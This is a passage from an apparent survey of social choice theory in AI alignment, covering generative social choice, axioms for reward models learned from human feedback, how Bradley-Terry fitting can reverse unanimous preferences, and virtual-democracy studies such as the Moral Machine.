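| People whose statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People whose statement captured their view less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The method did slightly better than the simple alternative. Its main advantage is the guarantee, which the researchers could check only indirectly. They looked for neglected groups by testing whether people preferred a statement from the other method's set of five. The largest such group contained five people for the new method and nine for the simple one, both well below the 20 that would violate the axiom. However, GPT-4o wrote all ten statements, so if it rarely expresses some view on abortion, neither set would contain that view and the test would miss the people who hold it.

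GPT-4o also answered the queries imperfectly. Its predictions of how people would rate a statement were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87 percent of the time. It failed at generative queries at first because it did not reliably identify which participants could agree on a statement. The researchers therefore grouped people with similar views in a separate clustering step, and GPT-4o wrote statements for those groups.

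Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a second paper titled *Generative Social Choice*, extend the guarantee to cover such errors, allowing predicted ratings to be off by some amount and the generated statement to have fewer supporters than the best possible one. The method still guarantees approximate representation, but the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. A neglected group now has to be larger, or its members have to prefer the other statement more strongly, to count as a violation. The method works without an estimate of how large the errors are.

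The measure of error for generated statements must cover every possible group of participants. If the model finds statements with 95 percent of the possible support for most groups but only 50 percent for members of a small religion, the guarantee for everyone is based on the 50 percent figure. A developer therefore can't rely on good average performance and has to find out which groups the model performs worst for.

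Boehmer and colleagues also change how much space each view gets. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A list with one equally long statement for each opinion would represent everyone, but readers might think the group was evenly divided. The method limits the total length, for example to 100 words, and requires the larger group's statements to fill nine-tenths of it. They noticed that GPT-4o often writes less than the limit allows, apparently because it searches among shorter statements, and they had to account for this in the mathematics. They report that the method did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality in tests on four datasets, drawn from drug reviews and an online discussion of city improvements.

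### Ranking behavior against all possible behavior

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) offers another way to avoid a list of options. It considers systems that move between a fixed set of situations and choose from a fixed set of actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Described this way, all possible policies form a geometric shape. A person's ranking of a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. The policy's Borda score is the sum of these fractions over everyone.

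Because the comparison covers every possible policy, nobody can gain by nominating an extra one. The method also ignores the scale on which people express their preferences. If everyone's reward functions were simply added up, doubling one person's numbers would double that person's influence without changing their preferences.

Suppose a chatbot can either answer a sensitive question or decline, so a policy is the share of the time it answers, from 0 to 100 percent. Of 100 people, 60 want it to answer as often as possible and 40 want it to decline as often as possible. Under the Borda count, the chatbot always answers, because that policy earns the most points. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, which lets a group with 60 percent of the people block a policy if all its members prefer more than 40 percent of the possible policies to it.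 The 60 can then block any policy under which the chatbot answers noticeably less than 60 percent of the time, and the 40 can block any policy under which it answers noticeably more, so the chatbot must answer about 60 percent of the time.

Clones can return through the way the actions are described. Suppose the designer splits "answer" into a short answer and a long one, and nobody cares about the length. Policies that answer often now fill more of the volume, because they can divide their answers between short and long in more ways. The fraction of policies that answer less than a share p of the time falls from p to p². The same veto rule that required the chatbot to answer 60 percent of the time now requires 77 percent (the square root of 0.6), although nobody's opinion about answering has changed.

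The method also requires each person's reward function and a manageable set of actions. It is better suited to a system that allocates donated food than to one that writes text. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and almost everyone would rank any sensible answer above nearly all of them, so the volumes would hardly differ between sensible answers.

### Letting participants write the options

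Another remedy is to let the people who judge the options write some of them. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used for national policymaking, participants submit statements and vote on one another's. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could likewise write the response they would prefer instead of choosing between two that the model wrote. The developer would then see answers that the model rarely produces.

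Open submission makes strategic nomination easier, so the rule needs to resist clones. Balanced justified representation does so because it depends on how many people prefer an absent statement, and a second copy of that statement has the same supporters as the first. Submitting many versions of one principle therefore gives its supporters no additional claim.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend using statements from both the model and the participants. The model would produce a set of statements, and participants would vote on those and on the ones other participants had written. The organizers would adopt the model's set only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group. Otherwise, they could repeat the process or choose a set that satisfied the axiom for the statements people had voted on. Fish and colleagues argue that this process is no worse than one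 without a language model, even if the model performs badly. However, people have to read and rate many statements, which the method was partly meant to avoid.

Statements written by participants are not necessarily better than generated ones. For random groups of four from the abortion survey, GPT-4o's predictions suggested that a person would prefer a generated compromise to a statement by another member of the group 74.5 percent of the time. But GPT-4o also wrote the compromises, so a bias in the model could affect both them and the predictions. Fish and colleagues say that researchers need to study and counteract bias against particular groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the method for high-stakes decisions. One useful test would have the members of each group rate both the best generated statement and the best one written by a member. An average like 74.5 percent can't replace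 that test, because a model could reach it by writing well for most people and badly for one group.

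## Must the rule follow unanimous and majority judgments?

If every evaluator prefers one answer to another, a rule that ranks the other answer higher ignores the clearest evidence people can give. Every standard voting rule avoids this mistake, including the Borda count, which reward models approximate when each response can have any score. In practice, a reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so it can make the mistake, as Luise Ge and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Later papers have studied when this happens and how to prevent it.

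### Rankings that a reward model cannot produce

In the linear model that Ge and colleagues use, each response is a list of numbers called features, and its score is a weighted sum of those features. Each evaluator has their own weights and ranks responses by the resulting scores. The aggregation rule must choose a set of weights to serve as the reward model. This matches a reward model made by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top. Halpern and colleagues describe this setup as a convenient special case, since developers often train the rest of the model too.

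Two axioms apply to the rule's choice of weights:

- Pareto optimality: if every evaluator ranks one response above another, the rule does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and some set of weights produces that ranking, the rule returns it.

The clause about weights is necessary because some majority rankings can't be produced by any weights. One example has five responses with three features each, and three evaluators with the weights shown in the table.

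| Response | Features | Evaluator 1: (3, 2, 1) | Evaluator 2: (1, 3, 2) | Evaluator 3: (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 0, 0) | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| B | (0, 20, 0) | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | (0, 10, 10) | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three evaluators prefer A to B, A to C, B to C and D to E, and all three prefer A, B and C to both D and E. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, E, with no cycle. The reward model has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Ranking A above B requires w₁ to be larger than w₂. Ranking B above C requires 20w₂ to be larger than 10w₂ + 10w₃, so w₂ must be larger than w₃. Ranking D above E requires w₃ to be larger than w₁, which is impossible if the other two conditions hold.

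In an ordinary election, officials can announce any ranking of the candidates, so this problem doesn't arise there. Here pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, and the rule has to overrule some majority. If a developer fits the Bradley-Terry loss to these judgments, the score leads approach 0.47 for A over B, 0.43 for B over C, and 0.07 for E over D. The fitted model puts D and E in the wrong order because they differ by only one unit on two features, while A, B and C differ by 10 or 20 units. Weights that put D ahead of E would cause much larger errors among A, B and C.

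### How fitting can contradict everyone

In that example the evaluators disagreed about D and E, so some error was unavoidable. Ge and colleagues prove that the same kind of fitting can also reverse a unanimous preference that the model could have matched.

Their theorem covers a wide class of loss functions. Let d be the amount by which the rejected response outscores the preferred one, and let ℓ(d) be the penalty. The theorem applies if some value of d gives a lower penalty than ℓ(0) and the penalty is either strictly convex, or convex and never falls as d rises. The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + e^d), and the hinge loss, both common in machine learning, meet these conditions. For every such loss, there is a set of responses and evaluators for which the best-fitting weights violate both axioms. This remains true even when everyone ranks every response and each person's ranking can be reproduced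 exactly by some set of weights. The theorem does not show how often violations occur.

A small example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy shows the problem. Four responses have scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two evaluators care only about helpfulness, and a third cares only about harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 |
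| W | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| X | 10 | −40 | 0.45 |
| Y | 100 | −120 | 0.86 |

All three evaluators prefer W to V, but the fitted reward model gives W the lower score. Its best-fitting weights are about −0.007 for helpfulness and −0.013 for harmlessness, so more of either quality lowers the score, although every evaluator wants more of one of them.

These weights fit the other five comparisons well. The evaluators split two to one on each of those, so the loss is lowest when the score gaps are modest, with Y scoring a little less than twice as much as X. But Y is ten times as helpful as X, so a positive weight on helpfulness alone would give Y ten times X's score. Y is only three times as harmful as X, so a positive weight on harmfulness and a negative weight on helpfulness bring the ratio closer to the right one. X then scores 40 × 0.013 − 10 × 0.007 = 0.45, and Y scores 120 × 0.013 − 100 × 0.007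 = 0.86. Getting W and V in the wrong order adds only about 0.01 to the loss per evaluator compared with a tie, because W and V are similar.

All the score differences depend on the same two weights, so comparisons between very different responses can outweigh a unanimous comparison between similar ones. Disagreement between evaluators also keeps the weights from growing indefinitely, which is one source of the limited capacity that Hollender and Kraiczy describe. Comparisons with larger differences have more influence on how the model uses that capacity.

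The mistake would have little effect on the answers in the table, since a gap of 0.02 would barely change how often a trained model gave either one. It can matter more for responses that nobody has compared, which the reward model also scores. A new response with 50 for both helpfulness and harmlessness would get −1.0, the lowest score of all, although every evaluator would prefer it to V and W.

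### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. When scores can take any value, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule. In the linear model, Ge and colleagues prove that fitting to majority choices satisfies pairwise majority consistency for any loss that never falls as the error grows and can go below ℓ(0). But they prove that no rule based only on majority choices can always satisfy Pareto optimality.

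Their proof uses five evaluators and nine responses with four features each. Eight of the responses have a 1 or a −1 on one feature and zeros elsewhere. The ninth, the central response, has 1/5 on all four. A majority prefers the central response to each of the others, but no weights can rank it first, because the feature with the weight furthest from zero always gives one of the other eight a higher score. The rule must therefore rank some response above the central one. Whichever response that is, Ge and colleagues construct five rankings with the same majority verdicts in which everyone prefers the central response to it. A rule that uses only the majority verdicts would still rank that response above the central one, contradicting the unanimous preference.

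They therefore designed a rule that also uses unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works in three steps:

1. Give each response a Copeland score by counting its majority wins.
2. Rule out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Fill the ranking from the top. At each position, choose the response with the highest Copeland score that some set of weights can put there, given the positions already filled.

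In the five-response example, the Copeland scores of A to E are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rule puts A first, B second and C third. D has the next-highest score, but any weights that rank A, B and C in that order also put E above D, so the rule puts E fourth and D last. It reverses only one of the ten majority verdicts, the one between D and E, which is the same one the ordinary fitting reverses. For the four responses V to Y, it returns the majority's ranking of Y, X, W, V, and so respects the unanimous preference for W over V.

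The rule also satisfies majority consistency, which requires it to rank a response first if most evaluators do. In the color example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, it would choose blue, while the Borda count picks red. If an evaluator moves the rule's top response higher in their own ranking, the rule still ranks that response first.

One drawback of the rule is how much computation it can require. Filling each position can mean testing every remaining response, and each test requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Five responses need at most 15 tests, but 2,000 responses could need about two million. The rule also lacks separability, the property that if two groups would each produce the same ranking, combining them produces that ranking too. In an example with seven responses, Ge and colleagues show that one response can come first in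 each of two groups and second when the groups are combined. They also tried adapting Kemeny's rule to the linear model. The adapted version is separable but not Pareto optimal, and requiring Pareto optimality makes it no longer separable.

Another difficulty is that the rule chooses a ranking, not a set of weights. Weights of (3, 2, 1) and (10, 9, 1) both rank the five responses A, B, C, E, D. But the first set puts a new response at (12, 0, 0) above one at (0, 15, 0), and the second set puts it below. Anyone training a chatbot cares about new responses, so they still have to choose between such sets of weights. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

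### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. They let the reward be a polynomial in the features rather than a weighted sum, and prove that for any fixed degree, some set of responses still leads the fitting to violate both axioms, for losses such as Bradley-Terry. A higher-degree polynomial handles the smaller examples but fails on larger ones. For degree d, their example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10.

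They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Even if the conjecture is correct, it would not show that large reward models often contradict unanimous preferences on the responses developers actually collect, because the proofs use responses placed very precisely to cause the failure.

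Choosing suitable comparisons can also fix the problem. For each comparison, the linear model uses only the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted weights satisfy Pareto optimality if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, provided at least two evaluators have weights that point in different directions. The guarantee holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. They also prove that covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary.

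A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example with V, W, X and Y, this alone puts W above V, because the comparison between them now counts as much as the others. Covering every direction is harder, because developers may have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones. Some directions in an embedding may also not correspond to any difference between real answers, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a meaningful standard for even coverage.

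Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Suppose the evaluators fall into two groups, each with its own set of weights. The axiom requires the rule to adopt the larger group's ranking, however small its majority. One person changing their mind could then reverse the whole reward model, and in many applications people may prefer something between the two rankings.

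### How far a reward model must depart from its features

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how much it costs to satisfy the axioms when the weights can't do so by themselves. They add a correction, called slack, to each response's score, so that

score = weighted sum of features + slack.

They then look for the weights and corrections that satisfy the axioms with the smallest total slack, counting the size of each correction regardless of its sign. Every preferred response must outscore its rival by at least a fixed margin, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. Without the limit on weights, a developer could multiply them all by a huge number and make the slack look negligible.

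Suppose the required margin in the five-response example is 1. Weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.85 give A a score of 20, B 19, C 18, E 1 and D 0.85. Adding 1.15 to D's score raises it to 2, and the scores then satisfy every majority verdict. No other weights need less total slack, because bringing D and E closer together would require larger corrections to A, B or C.

If the majority verdicts contain a cycle, the method orders the responses by how many contests they lose, fewest first, and drops the majority verdicts that contradict this order. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the method never drops a unanimous verdict and always keeps a Condorcet winner in first place. It solves one linear program, whereas leximax Copeland may need many. It also works when evaluators' preferences don't fit the linear model, whereas leximax Copeland returns nothing if no set of weights respects every unanimous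 preference. Nasipuri and colleagues also report that one step in Ge and colleagues' proof uses an incorrect set of weights but can be repaired without changing the theorem.

Slack can measure the problem but can't solve it in a deployed system, because a response that nobody has judged has no correction. The developer can keep only the weights, which still put E above D in the example. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also penalizes the weights for every comparison they get wrong. This version increases the total slack but leaves fewer errors once the developer discards the corrections.

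### How often do reward models break these axioms?

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the two versions on data from the Habermas Machine, which contains 2,710 small elections in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 elections at a time and represented each statement, together with its question, by 768 features from an existing language model. They fitted one set of weights to each sample, discarded any slack and counted how many verdicts the weights reversed.

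| Method | All verdicts reversed | Unanimous verdicts reversed | Other majority verdicts reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 2,979 seconds |
| Smallest slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 309 seconds |
| Smallest slack with a penalty for errors | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 722 seconds |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the verdicts were unanimous. The 500 elections contain at most 3,000 verdicts, so the standard fit contradicted roughly 17 unanimous groups and the best method roughly three. Violations therefore occur with real people's judgments, at least in linear models.

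But the comparison favors the new methods because it counts errors on the same verdicts they were fitted to. With 768 weights and only 500 sets of four statements, a method designed to satisfy as many verdicts as possible can do well partly by fitting the quirks of particular groups. Testing the weights on elections left out of the fitting would show how much of the improvement carries over.

The higher rate for majority verdicts is also hard to interpret because each group of five had its own members and opinions. If most of one group liked a statement in favor of a tax and most of another liked a similar statement against it, a reward model that scores statements by their content has to go against one group's majority. This counts as a violation even though no mistake has occurred. Reversing a unanimous verdict is better evidence of a problem, but five people may still agree by chance or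 because they share a background.

Unanimity also becomes rarer as more people judge a pair. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring the better of two answers, five people all prefer it 59 percent of the time, and 40 people all prefer it 1.5 percent of the time. Pareto optimality therefore almost never constrains a chatbot with thousands of evaluators, and it doesn't require the rule to follow a preference held by 99 percent of them. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely, but defend the axiom as a minimum standard that every ordinary voting rule meets.

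Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying the axiom to a constitution instead, with its principles as the voters. Three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, will often agree. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it is hard to defend a reward model that prefers the other answer. Developers could look for such cases by having a model judge pairs of responses on each principle separately, then checking whether the reward model ever contradicts all the principles. This takes less work than finding pairs on which many people agree.

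### One label per comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, reaches a more favorable conclusion about existing methods. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, summarize one of its results: if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. This assumption is realistic because developers often collect only one label per comparison.

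The link between majority labels and Copeland's rule suggests why this works. A single label per pair has the same effect as a majority label, so the fitting ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the top response wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on. The fitted scores therefore reproduce that ranking.

However, the majority in this result is only one evaluator per pair. Suppose 60 percent of the population favors the first response in each of three pairs, and a different random evaluator labels each pair. All three labels will match the population's majority only about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). So the result shows that RLHF follows its labels, but not that it follows what most people want. The reward model also uses the same parameters for similar comparisons under different prompts. When different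 evaluators label those comparisons differently, the labels together act like a divided vote, and the fitting can behave like the Borda count again.

Xiao and colleagues also propose changing the loss to follow majority verdicts. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the changed loss implements Copeland's rule and satisfies both axioms, but only if each response can have any score. Ge and colleagues' theorem about rules that use only majority verdicts shows that the loss cannot guarantee both axioms in the linear model.

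Xiao and colleagues also propose replacing majority criteria with preference matching, which applies to the model's answers instead of its ranking. It requires the model to give two answers in the same proportions as evaluators prefer them, as standard RLHF does in the earlier 60–40 example with β at 1. This avoids the sudden reversal at 50 percent that Hollender and Kraiczy object to, because the proportions shift only slightly when a few evaluators change their minds.

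Preference matching is not always possible with more than two answers. For the 23 voters with a majority cycle, the model would have to give A 12/11 times as often as B, B 13/10 times as often as C, and C 15/8 times as often as A. The product of these ratios should be 1, but it is about 2.7, so no set of probabilities matches all three splits. Preference matching is also a bad fit for some questions. If 10 percent of evaluators prefer an answer with the wrong drug dose, the model shouldn't give that answer to 10 percent of users.

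### Should majorities prevail on questions of value?

The drug example concerns a question of fact, on which a majority can correct individual mistakes. Ge and colleagues argue that when people disagree because of their values, it may be better to judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies than to treat evaluators' choices as noisy estimates of one truth. That doesn't settle which axioms are right, and the case for pairwise majority consistency is weaker than the case for Pareto optimality.

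The best argument for following the majority on questions of value is that any other way of deciding lets a minority overrule it. If 60 people want a chatbot to discuss assisted dying openly and 40 don't, ranking refusal higher would give each of the 40 more influence than each of the 60. This argument is strongest for one pair of options and one decision, but pairwise majority consistency applies it to every pair at once. In the example with V, W, X and Y, the axiom requires the ranking Y, X, W, V, which is exactly what the two evaluators who care about helpfulness want. The evaluator who cares about harmlessness agrees with them about W and V but is outvoted on every other pair, so Y, the most harmful response, ranks first.

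A developer can soften this without violating the axiom, which constrains only the order of the scores. In the assisted-dying case, the majority's answer can score higher while the trained model, with β at 1, still refuses 40 percent of the time.

The same fact weakens guarantees about unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues used a margin of 0.00001 in their tests. A response that everyone prefers could satisfy Pareto optimality with a margin that small, but even with β at 10 the trained model would choose it over its rival only 50.003 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the language model trained on it does not. A developer who wants unanimous preferences to count should therefore check how often the finished model gives the preferred answer.

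Even the requirement to follow unanimous judgments can be disputed when people have views about each other's lives. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule can accept every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide some matter that is their own business. Mishra applies this theorem to RLHF.

Sen's own example was about a novel, but it can be adapted to an AI system. Ann and Ben share an assistant that can write one sexually explicit story, for Ann or for Ben, or none at all. Ann dislikes such stories and would most like none to be written, but she would rather read one herself than let Ben read it. Ben enjoys them but thinks reading one would do Ann more good, so his first choice is a story for her and his last choice is no story.

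- Ann should be able to refuse a story for herself, so no story beats a story for Ann.
- Ben should be able to have one if he wants it, so a story for Ben beats no story.
- Both of them prefer a story for Ann to a story for Ben, so unanimity puts a story for Ann first.

Each outcome loses to another, so the assistant has to overrule Ann's choice for herself, Ben's choice for himself or the preference they share. Most people would overrule the shared preference because it depends on what each wants the other to read, but Pareto optimality makes no exception for such preferences. Developers who check a reward model for violations of unanimity would benefit from asking evaluators what they want in their own conversations, separately from what they think other people should see.

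## Can a rule work for millions of people who each judge very little?

Most of the criteria so far assume that the rule knows how everyone ranks the options. No AI developer has that information, because evaluators compare only a tiny share of the possible responses. Researchers want rules that are "scalable" enough for this situation, but they use the word in three senses:

- A rule can be cheap to compute, even with many voters and options.
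- A rule can be accurate when each person judges very little.
- A procedure can give better results as more people take part, which is what Klingefjord and colleagues mean.

Millions of voters add little difficulty to the computation. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and Ranked Pairs all work from one table showing how many people prefer each option to each other option, and a new voter only changes some numbers in it. Extra options add more difficulty. Kemeny's rule has to find the best of all possible rankings, of which there are 3.6 million for 10 options and more than two quintillion for 20. Good search methods can often skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

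The Borda count also needs few judgments from each person. It scores an option by its chance of beating a random rival, which a developer can estimate the way a pollster estimates support for a party. About 400 comparisons will usually give that chance to within five percentage points, whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Scoring a thousand responses to one prompt would take 200,000 comparisons, since each comparison counts towards two responses. Measuring the majority verdict on each of the 499,500 pairs equally well would take 400 comparisons per pair, or about 200 million in total.

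A Condorcet winner is easier to find than that. After a knockout tournament of 999 contests, only one response could still be the Condorcet winner, and it then has to be compared with the responses it has not met. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) uses "scalability" in this second sense and gives efficient methods for finding approximate winners under both the Borda and Condorcet standards. Close contests still take many comparisons under either standard. In the 23-voter example, C's win rate against a random rival is only 2.2 percentage points above B's, and a developer would need about 4,000 comparisons for each of them to be fairly sure which is ahead.

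### From the data to everyone and everything else

These estimates cover only the responses, prompts and people in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model also has to generalize to responses nobody judged, prompts nobody tested and people nobody asked. Training makes generalizing to new responses harder, because it pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, which may differ from the ones evaluators saw.

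*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats generalizing to new questions and new people as one statistical problem. An issue is a question with a fixed set of outcomes, such as which of two responses to a prompt is better. The data consist of randomly chosen issues, each with one randomly chosen person's opinion, so nobody has to give more than one judgment. The rule must then answer every issue, including those that nobody judged. It can choose only from a limited collection of complete sets of answers, such as those that some setting of the reward model could produce.

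For issues with two outcomes, an answer sheet's score is the chance that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sheet's score in the data is within ε of its score in the whole population if the number of judgments is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the collection is. V is the largest number of issues for which the collection includes every possible combination of answers. A reward model that adds up 768 weighted features has a VC dimension of at most 768.

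Qiu then considers a majority vote that picks the sheet agreeing with the most judgments in the data. The chosen sheet's true score is at most 2ε below the best available, because the score measured on the data can be at most ε too high for the chosen sheet and at most ε too low for the best one.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of people or issues, so a modest sample can represent a huge population. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many judgments, and doubling the flexibility takes slightly more than twice as many. A more flexible reward model may contain an answer sheet that suits people better, but it needs more data to find it reliably. The theorem does not specify c, so it shows how the requirement grows but not how many comparisons a developer needs.

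The guarantee also has conditions that AI training rarely meets. The people and issues in the data must be a random sample of those the system will encounter. If hired evaluators differ from users, collecting more of their comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the evaluators' views, not the users'. When issues have three or more outcomes, Qiu's guarantee covers only a finite list of issues, and the number of judgments required grows in proportion to the length of the list. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's for this case, so choosing a rule from samples doesn't avoid the trade-offs between axioms.

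Qiu's score also ignores how much an answer matters to people. It counts only how many of them agree with the answer, and no amount of data removes this limit.

### What one comparison per person cannot show

Halpern and colleagues give an example with two responses. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same total value, but many people would prefer the first because it treats nobody badly. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them, also favors the first. With two people, the first response scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

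Suppose each person compares the two responses once, following the Bradley-Terry model. Half of them each have a 73 percent chance of choosing the second response and the other half each have a 27 percent chance, so it gets 50 percent overall. If both responses were worth 2 to everyone, each person would choose at random, and the second would again get 50 percent. The data look the same whether the public is divided or indifferent, however many people answer.

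Asking each person to judge the same pair twice can distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one. If people didn't remember their first answer, members of the divided public would repeat their choice 61 percent of the time and members of the indifferent public 50 percent. A couple of hundred people would be enough to detect this difference. But if the second response were worth 2.2 to half the people and 1.8 to the rest, they would repeat their choice only 50.5 percent of the time, and detecting this would take about 80,000 people.

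In practice people remember their first answer, so the second question should be different but related. Suppose half the public wants frank answers about drugs and half wants frank answers about politics. One comparison per person can't show whether the two halves are the same people. If each person answers both questions, the developer can count how many want frankness on both.

Halpern and colleagues report that two research groups have found conditions under which such questions are enough. Both groups assume that a response's value to a person is a weighted sum of its features. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how the weights vary across the population, so a developer could pursue any measure of welfare, including Nash welfare. One group assumes that people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, the other that they always pick the response they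 value more. Both results assume an unlimited number of people, and the 80,000 above shows how many can be needed.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a finding by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals essentially everything about their preferences, again under certain conditions. The three answers about assisted dying show why this helps. Suppose half the public ranks them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every comparison between two answers splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But when people pick the best of three, nobody in this divided public chooses B, whereas a third of people would if all six rankings were equally common.

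Other signals can add information without more questions. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an evaluator takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could comment in their own words and a language model could convert the comments into ratings.

Most evaluators already judge more than one pair, so a developer may have this information without buying more judgments. But the developer loses it if they pool the comparisons without recording who made them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes recent calls to collect preferences by person or group instead, and points out that someone must then decide how to combine them.

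### Averaging the models of 1.3 million voters

One answer is to learn a model of each person from the few judgments they gave, then let the models vote on everything else. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

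1. Each person chooses between pairs of outcomes. An outcome has 23 features, including whether passengers or pedestrians die, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and how many people of each type are among the victims.
2. The researchers fit a set of weights to each person's choices. The weighted sum of an outcome's features is that person's score for it, and the chance of preferring one outcome depends on the gap between scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model but with a slightly different curve.
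3. They average everyone's weights into one set.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it chooses the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

Step 3 replaces the voters' 1.3 million models with their average weights because a car can't consult every model in a split second. This step also settles which rule the system uses. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, after this replacement, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any anonymous and neutral rule for which moving an option up the rankings never hurts it. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality all qualify. They agree here because averaging the weights has already combined everyone's preferences into a ranking of outcomes by average score.

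Averaging people's scores can favor an outcome that would lose a vote. Suppose 60 people score outcome X above Y by 2, and 40 people score Y above X by 4. In this model, about 59 percent of the votes would go to X. But the average gap is 0.4 in favor of Y, so the averaged model chooses Y and predicts that 66 percent of people would prefer it.

This seems to have been rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. However, both sides of this comparison rely on predicted votes, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

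They could check the individual models only with invented voters, whose true weights they knew. The table shows how often the model learned from a voter's comparisons picked the same winner among five options as that voter's true weights did.

| Features | Voters | With 30 comparisons each | With 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 40 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

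Accuracy rises with more comparisons and more voters and falls with more features. The real data had 23 features and only 14 comparisons per person. A model with 23 weights can reproduce almost any 14 choices, so fitting them gives little information about what the person would choose next. The real data also had far more voters than these tests, which helps if the individual models' errors are unrelated and cancel out in the average. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel in the same way, but averaging can't remove an error that most of the individual models share.

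### Rules that survive prediction errors

With fewer voters and more time, a system can consult a model of each person's judgments on every decision. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, used this approach, called virtual democracy, for the 412 Food Rescue project. Each participant made about 100 comparisons, and the resulting models correctly predicted a person's choice between two recipients about 90 percent of the time. Because hundreds of organizations can be eligible for one donation, every predicted ranking will contain errors. Kahng and colleagues therefore ask which rules are likely to give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true rankings.

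They assume that each pair of options in the wrong order multiplies a predicted ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. If two options are next to each other in a person's true ranking, the prediction puts them in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 80 percent when φ is 0.25.

The Borda count is provably robust to errors in predicting voters' judgments. If one option's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. No rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency, including Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs, can be robust in a similar sense.

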